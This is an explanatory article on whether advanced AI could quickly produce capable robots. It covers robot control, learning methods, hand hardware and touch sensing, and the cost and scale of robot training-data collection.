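# How advanced AI could speed up robotics, and how human workers could stand in for robots

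## How robots work and what is claimed for advanced AI

A robot is a machine that moves itself or the things around it under a program's control, using sensors to measure the results. The first factory robot, an arm called Unimate, was installed on a General Motors assembly line in New Jersey in 1961. By 2024, about 4.7 million industrial robots were in operation worldwide, typically welding, painting, assembling or packing. Robots that could do varied work in an ordinary kitchen or repair shop are much less mature.

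Many forecasts of advanced AI predict that this will change quickly. In these forecasts, an AI that could do the work of researchers would soon find out how to control robots well and build better ones, and until then it could get physical work done by instructing people. Sceptics reply that experiments with real machines take time, however clever the experimenter is. Who is right depends on engineering details, starting with what a robot consists of.

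### The parts of a robot

*Robot Learning* (Capuano, Pascal and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical robot arm as a chain of nearly rigid links and joints that ends in an end-effector, which is a gripper or a tool such as a screwdriver. Actuators, usually electric motors with a gearbox or screw, move the joints. The sensors include cameras, touch sensors and gauges that measure the robot's own joint positions (proprioception).

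Software connects the sensors to the actuators, usually in two layers. The policy sets a target for each joint. The low-level controller compares that target with the joint's measured position and adjusts the motors to close the gap, often hundreds of times a second. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) represents a policy as π(u | x), the probability of taking action u when the robot and its surroundings are in state x. A policy can be anything from a lookup table to a neural network with billions of parameters. The layers run at different speeds. In the book's drone example, the 3D map updates about twice a second and the flight controller about 200 times.

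Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes how these parts work together when one of the company's humanoid robots puts a cup in a dishwasher. A slow network, called System 2, processes camera images and a plain-language instruction, and outputs a goal as a set of numbers. A faster network, System 1, combines that goal with readings from the head cameras, palm cameras, fingertips and joints, and produces a target for every joint from the legs to the fingers 200 times a second. When the closing hand hides the cup from the head cameras, the palm cameras still show it, and fingertip sensors that detect forces as small as three grams register the contact. A third network, System 0, turns the joint targets into actuator commands 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced as it carries the cup to the rack. The actuators move, the sensors take new readings and the cycle repeats. Systems 1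 and 2 together form what is usually called the policy. System 0 is the low-level controller, but it is a trained network that replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

Figure AI released its demonstration on 27 January 2026 (Ngo 2026, *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*). The robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, performing 61 separate actions without human help. The evidence is a single filmed run reported by the company itself, and Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that such a video may show the one success in 100 attempts. A long task also gives a robot more chances to fail. If each of the 61 actions succeeded 99 times in 100, and the robot could not recover from a failure, it would finish the sequence about 54 percent of the time.

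### Why factory arms needed a program for every motion

Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, yet none of them could have loaded that dishwasher. Unimate worked by replay. An operator moved the arm through the job once, and the machine stored its joint angles and repeated them. The principle has lasted. Recording waypoints with a teach pendant, a hand-held control box, has been the standard way to program industrial robots for decades, according to *Location-Independent Robot-Assisted Finishing Using Digital Twins and Extended Reality* (2026). Replay suits these machines because they return to a recorded position more accurately than they reach a commanded coordinate. An arm may miss the coordinate by a millimetre and still come back to a recorded position within a tenth of a millimetre every time.

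But if the cup stands three centimetres to the left of where it should be, the gripper misses it. Factories solved this problem by controlling the robot's surroundings. Gammelli and colleagues describe how engineers design the production line so that nothing unexpected happens. Some factory robots use cameras or force feedback, but engineers generally anticipate the variation and set the response in advance.

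Calculating the motion, instead of recording it, helps less than one might expect. Take a flat arm with two links of length l and joint angles θ₁ and θ₂. The position of its tip is

x = l cos θ₁ + l cos(θ₁ + θ₂)
y = l sin θ₁ + l sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

To reach a cup, the controller has to solve these equations backwards, from the position to the angles, which roboticists call inverse kinematics. For this toy arm, that takes only school trigonometry. Capuano and colleagues note that for a real arm among obstacles there is often no exact formula, and that the answer gives only the final pose, so an expert or a planning program must still supply the path. Contact with objects adds another difficulty, because friction, soft objects and slipping grasps are hard to model, and a modest error in the model can completely change the outcome.

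The cost of automation came largely from preparation. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, attributes this to robot arms that could neither see nor think, so people had to program every motion in advance at massive cost. Much of that cost recurs whenever the product changes. *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (2026) explains that engineers must program the new behaviour, check it against the layout of the robot's work area and validate it before anyone can trust it in production.

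### Policies that learn

The alternative is to train the policy. In imitation learning, people demonstrate the task, so nobody has to write rules for what counts as a good grasp. They often do this by teleoperation, which means controlling the robot's movements directly. The recordings pair the sensor measurements with the person's actions. Training then adjusts a neural network until its output, given the same measurements, is as close as possible to the person's action.

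When a robot learns by copying demonstrations, small errors compound. If its hand drifts a centimetre from the demonstrated path, the camera images differ from any in the recordings, so the next action is a little worse and the drift grows. Gammelli and colleagues call this covariate shift, meaning that the situations in which a policy is used differ from those in its training. If the expert never fumbles a cup, the recordings contain no examples of how to recover from a fumble.

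Reinforcement learning dispenses with the demonstrator. The policy tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and changes so as to raise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive moments and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The method can discover movements that no person demonstrated, and it needs no prior model of the physics. It does need a very large number of attempts, and a reward that really captures the goal. If the only reward comes when the cup stands upright in the rack, the algorithm must work out which of several thousand earlier movements deserved the credit. On a physical robot, every failed attempt also takes real time and may cost a cup.

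For that reason, much reinforcement learning happens in simulation. Figure trained System 0 entirely in simulation, with more than 200,000 environments running in parallel. It combined the two methods by rewarding System 0 for tracking recorded human movement. The company had over 1,000 hours of these recordings.

Robotics now centres on the vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the design to RT-2, which Google researchers published in 2023. Developers start with a network that has already learned from images and text on the web, then train it further on robot data until it produces actions. The resulting policy, written π(A | I, ℓ, q), takes images I, an instruction ℓ and joint readings q, and outputs a "chunk" A of the next several actions.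 It outputs several at once because these networks compute only a few times a second, while smooth motion needs tens of commands a second. The definition in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) covers only models that produce the movement themselves, so it excludes systems that merely choose from a set of ready-made skills.

This design lets robotics benefit from progress in general AI, since a better general model can become the starting point for a better robot policy. It is less clear how much carries over, because a robot can recognize an object without being able to pick it up. Kadam and Parsa report that in tests of one such model, π0.5, the web data mainly helped with objects missing from the robot data, and its effect on overall task success was not statistically significant.

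### The argument for fast robotics

The forecasts start from the intelligence explosion, a hypothesised rapid rise in AI capability once AI automates AI research. Its simplest version is arithmetic. If AI takes over half of the researchers' work and does it in almost no time, research goes twice as fast; at 90 percent it goes ten times as fast, and at 99 percent a hundred times. Applied to robots, the argument runs:

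1. AI automates research, so skilled research effort stops being scarce.
2. Robot control is a research problem: what it lacks is better training methods, better models and better use of data.
3. Robot design is a research problem too, covering hands, actuators, sensors and materials.
4. Physical trials need not hold this work back, because AI can choose a few informative ones, run many in parallel, or replace them with simulation.
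5. Therefore capable robots follow soon after AI that can do research.

A related claim is that, until robots can operate themselves, people can do the physical work under detailed AI instruction or pilot robots remotely. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes AI-directed human labour as the first stage of a boom in physical production, and guesses that physical output might rise about tenfold. Workers would wear cameras and microphones and receive advice in real time.

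Newman doubts that robots will soon follow advanced AI, but says the belief is widespread in the San Francisco AI scene. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job must already have mastered real-time control and spatial reasoning, so it could run a machine directly, without doing robotics research first. He considers existing hardware good enough for this. Forethought expects physical work to be automated later and more slowly than mental work, partly because a trained AI can run as millions of copies at once, while each robot has to be built in a factory.

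### The sceptical reply

The reply can take the same form:

1. Nobody knows that a new policy or part works until a physical robot has tried it, because simulation leaves things out.
2. Trials run at physical speed. A month of wear takes a month.
3. Somebody has to make the parts, deliver them and wear them out before the next design can benefit.
4. Knowledge of physical work is often unwritten. People carry it in their hands, and neither text nor ordinary video records how hard they pressed.
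5. Therefore automated research shortens the thinking between trials much more than the trials themselves, and capable robots arrive after a substantial delay.

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* sets out much of this case. Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that today's humanoid robots will not become dexterous despite the money being spent on training them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects a great deal from AI but has also said that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, reads this as a reminder of physical limits.

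Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI who now runs an industrial startup, goes further and rejects the arithmetic behind the intelligence explosion. InternetUA's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026) summarises an interview in which he argued that experiments run short of physical resources before they run short of researchers, even in AI, where the scarce resource is chips. He estimated that the use of those chips for new discoveries is at about 35 percent of the optimum and thought full automation might raise it to 90 percent, a one-time gain of roughly 2.6 times. If he is right about computing, physical resources should limit robotics even more, because each experiment needs a machine, a room and objects to handle.

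Published dates do little to settle the matter. Scientific American sets Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, who in March 2025 spoke of "a few-years-away problem", against Brooks, who wrote that September that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years off. Neither man was counting from the arrival of automated research, which is the point the argument counts from. Its separate claims are easier to test:

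| Claim | What tests it |
|---|---|
| AI can automate robotics research | AI agents that choose, run and interpret robot experiments |
| Control is a research problem | The supply of training data, and how well general-purpose AI models operate robots |
| Design is a research problem | Robot bodies that AI designs and people then build |
| Trials can be few, parallel or simulated | How well simulated results carry over to physical robots, and how long prototypes and parts take |
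| People can stand in for robots | The performance of workers under AI instruction and of remote pilots |

Workers directed by AI could also help with robot trials by assembling prototypes, resetting experiments and piloting robots to collect training data. This would ease a shortage of skilled laboratory workers, but it would not shorten durability tests, because a gearbox would take just as long to wear out.

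## Whether control, data or hardware holds robots back

A robot that cannot load a dishwasher may have a poor control policy, too little training data, or hands that would fail under any policy. The cause matters to the forecasts because AI research could improve a policy much more easily than a gearbox. *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024) describes a rush to build billions of robots soon after AI masters their control. That is plausible only if control is the main thing robots lack.

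A teleoperation test can help show whether hardware or control is holding a robot back. A skilled person tries to do a task by controlling the robot remotely. If the person succeeds, the robot's motors, joints and cameras are good enough for that task, and the robot lacks only the ability to use them by itself. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, applies this reasoning in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026). He says that today's hardware is "incredibly capable" with a human brain in charge, and that people who blame it are making excuses.

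### What people have done through robots

Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, others have built underwater structures with remote-controlled submersibles, and surgeons have operated through machines. Binder takes this as proof that a machine under competent control can do skilled physical work, and concludes that hardware is not the bottleneck. He gives no speeds or success rates, though, and he notes that remote control was worthwhile only when a person could not be physically present. Even a very slow manipulator is useful in a radioactive cell.

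More recently, people have also begun piloting robots through household chores, mostly to record demonstrations for research. Brooks quotes a colleague, Benjie Holson, who says the operator usually moves a second copy of the robot, or wears a virtual-reality headset, and repeats an activity of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times. Holson guesses from videos that the robots are precise to about one to three centimetres, which is enough to fold towels and T-shirts by pinching, pulling and letting go.

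Some of these demonstrations have led to robots that work without a human operator. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples, adjusting to differences in size and firmness. Its simple grippers were sufficient for that task.

A reader commenting on Inference Magazine's article argues that people learn to use an unfamiliar teleoperated robot in hours, so an AI that could not do the same would hardly count as the product of an intelligence explosion. This fits Binder's view that advanced AI could run machines directly, but the commenter cites no measurements of how quickly people learn or how well they perform afterwards.

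### What the test leaves out

A failed test is only weak evidence that the hardware is inadequate, because the fault may lie in the link between the operator and the robot. Holson says operators typically lack force readings from the robot's wrists, control over the fingers beyond opening and closing them, and a sense of touch. A program connected directly to the motors and sensors might succeed where the operator failed.

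Demonstrations can also make the hardware look more capable than it is, because demonstrators choose their tasks and success on one staircase does not imply success on the next. When Quanta Magazine asked Scott Kuindersma, until recently of Boston Dynamics, and Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics whether their humanoids could handle any stairs or doorway, neither would say yes.

Moving slowly also hides problems. Pulkit Agrawal of MIT compares this to pushing a chair with a car. A driver who creeps forward can place the chair precisely without thinking about force, but at higher speed a small error becomes a hard knock. This is partly why Boston Dynamics' Atlas moves slowly when it grasps car parts but gracefully when it touches only the floor. An operator who takes four minutes to do a one-minute job passes the teleoperation test but doesn't show that the robot could do the job at a worker's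 pace.

Robot demonstrations end before parts wear out, so they don't show how durable a robot is. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how much durability matters. Cotra, of the AI evaluator METR, leans towards the view that poor control holds humanoids back more than poor hardware, as she thinks it did with self-driving cars. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, puts more weight on hands, running time and repairs. A robot is of little use if a motor in its elbow wears out after a week and it has to go back to the factory. Lee's example is Starship's delivery robot, a box on wheels that travels at four miles an hour. Six years ago it seemed ready to spread everywhere, but it still hasn't, though the company has grown a great deal. Lee suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profit margins explain this better than any missing breakthrough.

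The test can also miss hardware that is too fragile for learning, as the history of walking robots shows. Researchers had tried reinforcement learning on robots for years, but according to Sangbae Kim of MIT, a robot with conventional motors broke whenever it executed a policy imperfectly. His group developed electric actuators that give way under impact, and after those became cheap, learned walking took off. A careful human pilot would never have revealed the problem, because a learning policy often needs a body that survives thousands of mistakes and a careful pilot does not.

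### Why so few people pilot robots

Sceptics infer that existing robot bodies are not good enough for most manual jobs. If they were, employers could hire people in low-wage countries to pilot them over the internet instead of waiting for AI. Plenty of people would take such work, yet very few have it.

Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour. If remote pilots controlled it for $1 an hour, the saving would fall only to $29 an hour, and the robot would still pay for itself in about six weeks. An employer who believed that a piloted robot could match a worker would therefore have a strong financial reason to buy one.

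Slowness and breakdowns make the robot much less profitable. At a third of a worker's speed, it does $10 worth of work an hour, which leaves $9 after the pilot's wage. It then has to work for about 3,300 hours to earn back its price, which it can't do if it wears out after a few hundred.

One reply to the sceptics is that remotely piloted robots may perform poorly because of delay. Light in optical fibre takes about 100 milliseconds to travel 10,000 kilometres and back, and cameras and computers add to that. Communications of the ACM's *Why Dexterous Hands Matter for Embodied AI* gives the time limits for a dexterous hand as roughly 10 to 20 milliseconds for perception and 1 to 5 for control. A computer inside the robot can meet those limits, but a pilot on another continent cannot. Clumsy interfaces may also hold pilots back, and AI control would remove that handicap too.

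The remaining reply, that the machines cost too much, has weakened. *Humanoid Robots in 2026* (Harper, 2026) found that the Chinese manufacturer Unitree listed humanoids from $4,900 in August 2026, with its H2 model at $29,900. But these prices are recent, and businesses may not have had time to respond. Binder would add that nobody had much reason to develop general-purpose bodies while only people could control them. The rarity of piloted robots is decent evidence that existing systems lack something besides intelligence, but we can't tell from it what is missing. AI would remove the problem if it is delay or the interface, but not if it is weak or fragile hands.

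### Human and robot hands compared

Inference Magazine argues that hardware holds robots back, citing figures from the newsletter Construction Physics. An average man can lift at least 20 kilograms in each hand, while the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 can carry 9 kilograms and the Shadow Dexterous Hand can carry 4 kilograms. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while one robot hand has 17 touch sensors and another has 94. Communications of the ACM gives more detailed measurements, some of which favour the robots.

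| Measure | Human hand | Robot hands |
|---|---|---|
| Load carried in one hand | At least 20 kg for an average man | 9 kg (Robonaut 2); 4 kg (Shadow) |
| Force of a fingertip pinch | About 69 newtons | A few dozen newtons per fingertip in research hands |
| Touch receptors or sensors | About 17,000 | 17 and 94 in the hands cited |
| Spatial detail felt by a fingertip | 2.8 to 3.5 mm between two points | 0.03 to 0.1 mm in the best camera-based fingertips |
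| Sensitivity to force | Notices a change of about 0.16 newtons at 1 newton | Typical error of about 0.026 newtons, for forces below 0.8 newtons |
| Small parts | Places and removes 7 mm pegs in seconds | Many tests still use objects of a centimetre or more |

Robot hands are weaker than human hands, but the raw figures for payload and grip strength probably exaggerate the gap. *International norms for adult handgrip strength* (Tomkinson, Lang and colleagues, 2024) defines grip strength as maximal isometric force, the hardest squeeze a person can manage on a handle that does not move. Payload is the weight a hand can carry, which also depends on friction. Two fingertips that each press with force F can hold up a weight of at most 2μF, where μ is the coefficient of friction. With μ at 0.5, a 69-newton pinch holds about 7 kilograms, but on a greasy surface with μ at 0.2 it holds less than 3.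 A manufacturer's payload is also usually a load for regular use, whereas a strength test records a person's best effort.

Counts of touch sensors are even harder to compare directly. *Properties of cutaneous mechanoreceptors in the human hand related to touch sensation* (1984) puts the number of touch-sensitive nerve units in the hand's hairless skin at 17,000. Two of the four types respond mainly to changes, and the other two keep responding to steady pressure. *Data-driven design guide for vibrotactile display layouts by continuous mapping* cites an estimate of up to 241 units per square centimetre in the fingertips and about 58 in the palm. A robot fingertip may instead contain a single camera that films a soft skin from the inside. The camera counts as one sensor, but it picks up surface detail smaller than the two-point figure for people. That figure doesn't fully measure human touch,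 since people can also tell apart textures that differ by only nanometres.

Newer robot hands have improved more in touch than in payload. Unitree's Dex5-1 can grasp up to eight pounds, or about 3.6 kilograms, according to Halsing (2025), in *Unitree releases new Dex5-1 humanoid robot hand*. That is less than half the payload of Robonaut 2, which went to the International Space Station in 2011. Queen Mary University of London's *Robotics team develops hand with unprecedented human-like touch* (2025) presents a research hand that has sensors distributed across it and can pick up two objects at once. In January 2026, Figure reported that its robot's fingertips had a sensitivity of three grams. That is about 0.03 newtons, close to the smallest forces that the best laboratory fingertips can estimate.

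Communications of the ACM concludes that robots can beat human fingertips on some individual measures but remain far behind when sensing, movement, control and durability have to work together. Industrial practice supports this. Brooks points out that the German company Schunk sells over 1,000 varieties of gripper with two parallel jaws, while nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. Cotra asks whether $100 million could buy a great robot hand today, and the answer would settle much of the dispute. If it could, the shortage is commercial, but if nobody knows how to build one, it is a research problem, much of it in hardware.

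### Whether robots can learn dexterity without touch data

Even a well-made robot hand needs a policy to control it, and Brooks thinks developers are training theirs on the wrong data. He compares robotics with speech recognition, image labelling and language models, where machine learning has succeeded. In each case, he argues, engineers first put the data into a form that kept what mattered to people. Speech systems, for instance, cut sound into slices of about 25 milliseconds and separate the frequencies, using techniques that descend from work on keeping telephone speech intelligible. Engineers have no such tradition to draw on for touch, since people have never developed a way to record it, send it elsewhere and play it back.

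Position data alone leave out something essential, as the standard method of force control makes clear. Engineers program an arm to behave as if a spring and a shock absorber connected it to its target:

F = k(x_target − x) − dv

Here F is the force the arm applies, x its position, v its velocity, k the stiffness of the imaginary spring and d the strength of the damping. Suppose the target lies one centimetre behind the surface of a whiteboard and the arm is at rest against it. A pen held by the arm presses on the board with 1 newton if k is 100 newtons per metre, and with 100 newtons, enough to ruin the tip, if k is 10,000. The arm has the same target and stops in the same place in both cases, so videos of its position could look identical.

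Brooks illustrates the value of touch with films from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly but still lights a match, taking about four times as long. She could still feel forces through her muscles and the rest of her hand, so the films show the effect of losing only part of what a robot might lack.

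When Brooks wrote in September 2025, Figure was planning to train its humanoids on first-person video of people at work, and Tesla had workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras. Brooks was right about the general pattern, and people inside the industry largely agree. Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, told Quanta Magazine that vision-language-action models basically learn to move between poses. Her team was surprised by how much this could achieve, but she thinks even an internet-sized amount of such data would probably not be enough.

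Some researchers already record touch. At MIT, Daniela Rus's laboratory fits volunteers with sensors that log fingertip pressure, muscle movement and gaze while they chop vegetables and pour liquids. Brooks praises a device from Agrawal's group that holds a robot hand about 10 centimetres from the wearer's own. The robot's fingers copy the wearer's, and touch sensors record the contact. Four months after Brooks's essay, Figure's new system was using fingertip readings to control the robot. These efforts are tiny compared with the web's supply of pictures and text, but they are the kind of work that Brooks says the field needs.

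Other sensors might also substitute for human-like touch. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation between Cotra and Lee, relays an analogy with self-driving cars, whose cameras are worse than human eyes but which also use radar and laser ranging. When a reader suggested something similar to Brooks, he replied that he had no objection and was criticizing the plan to rely on ordinary cameras alone, which is a much narrower claim than his title suggests.

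Binder replies that useful work needs less dexterity than Brooks assumes. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which are two rigid fingers worked by a cable, with no sense of touch. The example is good, although wearers feel the pull of the cable through their bodies and have a lifetime's experience of handling things. Binder also expects factories to change. Engineers can bolt a drill to a robot's arm so that it doesn't have to hold the drill in its fingers. Even Lee thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people had fitted machines with bigger knobs.

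Brooks does not really dispute this, because he is testing the humanoid companies' promise that their robots will do everything people do without any restructuring of the work. A commenter mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch but lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from most people's and would not be enough for factory work or nursing. Nobody without touch can reach into a bag, tell several objects apart without looking and pull out the right one. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks forecasts that the dexterity of deployable robots will remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He could be right about that even if robots with simple grippers take over a large share of physical work.

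### More data or better methods

Roboticists also disagree about whether to collect far more data or to find methods that need less. Six of them debated the question at a conference in Atlanta in May 2025, and *Science Robotics* published the exchange that August as *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025). The organisers assigned the sides, so the exchange is a better guide to the arguments than to the balance of opinion. Grassmann (2025) notes in *Will Data Solve Robotics?* that the speakers' personal views were much closer together.

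Rus argued for data, saying that neat physical models fail outside controlled settings. Nobody can write the equations for folding a heap of laundry. Tedrake's evidence was the apple-slicing robot, which began to recover from errors as his team added demonstrations of different tasks. Programmers had previously written such recovery behaviors by hand. This result is directly relevant to the compounding errors of imitation learning, but an impressive demo does not establish how often the robot fails.

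On the other side, Aude Billard of the Swiss university EPFL argued that a training example is valuable only for the new information it adds, so collecting data for sheer volume is wasteful. Frank Park of Seoul National University worried that failures in even a fraction of a percent of cases can be catastrophic. He wants robots to start with built-in knowledge of force and motion. In 2026 he told Quanta Magazine that the vision-language-action design is "just all wrong". Leslie Kaelbling of MIT described a trade-off in which the more designers build into a robot, the less it has to learn.

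The data camp also called for different kinds of data and for designs that need less of it. Rus said that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is a poor fit for robots, and she favours designs that need less data. Tedrake said that robots need to learn from force, motion and touch as well as from words and pictures. It Can Think's *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* predicts that data will eventually solve robotics, and credits the recent boom to cheap equipment for recording demonstrations. But it also predicts that human demonstrations will run out, after which robots would have to improve through their own practice.

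Ken Goldberg of Berkeley, who moderated the debate, accepts in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) that learning from data will prevail in the end, but calculates that collecting enough with current methods might take 100,000 years. He would combine learned policies with older, hand-written methods for planning and control, so that robots become reliable enough to do paid work and gather data as they go. His examples are Waymo's robot taxis and the parcel-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded. Ambi's machines drop a package a few times an hour, and a person then helps out. The drawback is that the data come from jobs that robots can already nearly do, so parcel sorting may lead to parcel stacking, but repairing a boiler remains a long way off.

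If people really can learn to pilot an unfamiliar robot in hours, then a good enough learner needs very little data from that robot, and the data shortage is partly a fault of present algorithms. But human pilots already have decades of experience in handling objects, and a nervous system that evolved for it. It is an open question whether an AI could get the equivalent from video, simulation and a modest amount of practice. If it could, automated research could help a great deal. Physical trials would still slow progress, as Inference Magazine cautions, whereas researchers can test a better language model entirely on a computer.

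The answer also depends on the job. Control and data are more likely to limit a two-fingered robot that folds towels slowly in a laboratory. Hardware limits such as strength, touch and wear matter more for a robot that has to assemble small parts at a worker's speed all year.

| What holds robots back | What AI research could contribute | What would still take physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A general AI that pilots existing robots directly | Practice on each type of robot and tests of reliability |
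| Learning methods | Policies that learn more from each example | Robot trials to find out which methods work |
| Training data, including touch | Better simulators and better choices of what to record | Fitting sensors and recording people or robots at work |
| Engineered structure | Fast writing and checking of planning and control software | Enough hours in service to expose rare failures |
| Hands and touch sensors | New materials, mechanisms and sensor layouts | Building prototypes and handling real objects with them |
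| Durability and repair | Predictions of wear and designs that are easier to mend | Long periods of use, with repairs and redesign |

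## Collecting training data for robots

Developers of language models did not have to produce their main training material, because people had already written it for other purposes. Nobody had to label the text either, because the model learns by predicting what comes next in a passage, and training corrects its predictions against what the writer wrote. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the internet. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) puts the figure for the largest models now at tens of trillions.

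Robot policies are trained on sensor readings paired with movements, which ordinary life doesn't produce. Someone folding a shirt may be filmed, but their joint angles and the forces they apply aren't recorded.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg gets his figure of 100,000 years by measuring both kinds of data in time. A person would need about that long to read and view everything used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported when he wrote contained about one year of recordings, which many operators working in parallel had made in less than a year. If robotics keeps adding one year of data per year, it will need 100,000 years to catch up.

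The conversion from tokens to years depends on the assumed reading speed and on which model's training data is converted. *The Scale of Robot Training* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2026) assumes 300 words a minute and 1.3 tokens per word. Someone who read at that speed day and night would get through about 205 million tokens a year. Twenty trillion tokens would take 98,000 years, close to Goldberg's figure, but GPT-3's 300 billion would take only about 1,500. GPT-3 could already write passable prose, so a robot equivalent might be worth having.

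The assumed rate of collection matters even more. Goldberg's gap is 876 million hours. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, a November 2025 announcement by the robotics company Generalist, gives a rate of over 10,000 new hours a week, which would close the gap in about 1,700 years. The Chinese retailer JD plans to gather 10 million hours in two years, according to *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* by the journalist 易 (2026). At that rate, closing the gap would take 175 years. A collector who began with a million hours a year and doubled the rate annually would need about ten years. But these companies mostly record people, and such recordings lack much of the information a robot needs.

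Goldberg's comparison also assumes that a robot needs as many hours of data as a language model, and nobody knows whether it does. Practitioners at a discussion reported in Huxiu's *拆解具身的100万小时* (2026) said that targets such as "a million hours" mostly come from converting text tokens, and that nobody can yet confirm or refute them. An hour of reading and an hour of folding towels don't contain the same amount of information. Vision-language-action models also start with knowledge from the web, and a machine that only sorts parcels needs far less data than a general-purpose one. The estimate shows roughly how little robot data existed in 2025, but we can't use it to predict when robots will have enough.

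### What each method records and costs

Teleoperation is the most direct method. *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (2026) describes a station with two arms, an overhead camera and a camera on each wrist. The cameras take 60 images a second, and the arms send their state 200 times a second. The operator presses a foot pedal at the end of each step and labels every attempt as a success or a failure.

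Because the data come from the robot itself, every recorded movement is one that the robot can make. But each hour of recording takes up the time of both a robot and a person. 易 gives the Chinese market price as 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour, roughly $70 to $140. Potter says only a fraction of the recordings seems useful for training. Generalist says the movements are slower and less fluid than a person's own, and attributes this to delays, a poor view and the lack of force feedback.

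Handheld grippers let people collect training data without a robot. The demonstrator does the task while holding a robot-style gripper with a camera on it. *UMI-Live for In-The-Wild Bimanual Robotics Data Collection* (2026) trains policies on the camera images, opening width and path of each of two such grippers. Data from portable equipment cost 100 to 300 yuan an hour, according to 易. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 90 percent of its handheld recordings were usable. The software works out the gripper's position from the camera images, and it can lose track in front of plain surfaces. The recordings also contain no joint angles or motor forces. Another program has to turn the gripper's path into joint commands, and a robot arm may be unable to follow a path that was easy for a human arm.

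First-person video, which the industry calls egocentric data, doesn't require a gripper either. People wear a camera while they do their ordinary work. 易 describes a garment factory that pays a sewing-machine operator an extra 10 yuan an hour to wear one on her head. Software then estimates how the camera moved and where the wearer's hands were. In *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), it tracks 21 points on each hand.

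This method loses the most information. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) describes its video as "action-free", meaning it includes no robot commands. The video also lacks the touch data that Brooks considers essential. Such data remain scarce; Huxiu mentions one collection of 3,000 hours, and its panel blamed the shortage more on sensing equipment than on AI models.

First-person video may also cost more than it seems to. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) cites an unnamed expert's estimate that an hour costs about 100 yuan to capture and another 500 to 700 to prepare for training. That would eliminate most of the saving over teleoperation. But suppliers sell portable data for 100 to 300 yuan, which they could hardly do if all of it needed that much work, so the expert's estimate probably applies to footage prepared to a customer's specifications. Rejected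 footage adds to the cost. When 易 tried the work on a crowdsourcing platform, about 30 minutes of wiping tables and similar chores produced just over 20 minutes of accepted video, which earned less than 10 yuan.

### The largest collections

Teleoperation datasets are still small. The largest open one, ABC-130K, comes from *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026). It contains 134,806 episodes of about a minute and a half each, covering 195 tasks. An earlier dataset, AgiBot World, has about 3,000 hours recorded on a robot that costs $30,000.

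Collections of human movement have grown much faster. The startup Build AI went from 10,000 hours of open video to about a million in five months, according to *10 Egocentric Datasets Reshaping Robotics and AI in 2026*, a blog post by the data vendor Labellerr. Nvidia used one large collection for a world model that VentureBeat covered in February 2026. In November, Nvidia publicly released a tenth of a much larger collection (O'Shei, 2026, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*). *Ep#102* (Paxton, 2026) introduces another open collection, from the company Lightwheel.

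| Collection | Reported | Hours | Contents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-130K | June 2026 | 3,553 | Teleoperated two-armed robots | Allshire and colleagues |
| EgoScale | February 2026 | 20,854 | First-person video | Zheng and colleagues |
| DreamDojo-HV | February 2026 | 44,000 | First-person video | VentureBeat |
| EgoSuite-Open100K | September 2026 | 100,000 | First-person video | Paxton |
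| GEN-0 training data | November 2025 | 270,000 | People using wearable devices | Generalist |
| GR00T 2 training data | November 2026 | Over 400,000 | First-person video, used with other data | 易 |
| GEN-1 training data | April 2026 | Over 500,000 | People using wearable devices | Generalist |
| Egocentric-1M | April 2026 | About 1,000,000 | First-person video | Labellerr |
| Human-1M | November 2026 | 1,000,000, of which 100,000 open | First-person video with head and hand tracking | O’Shei |

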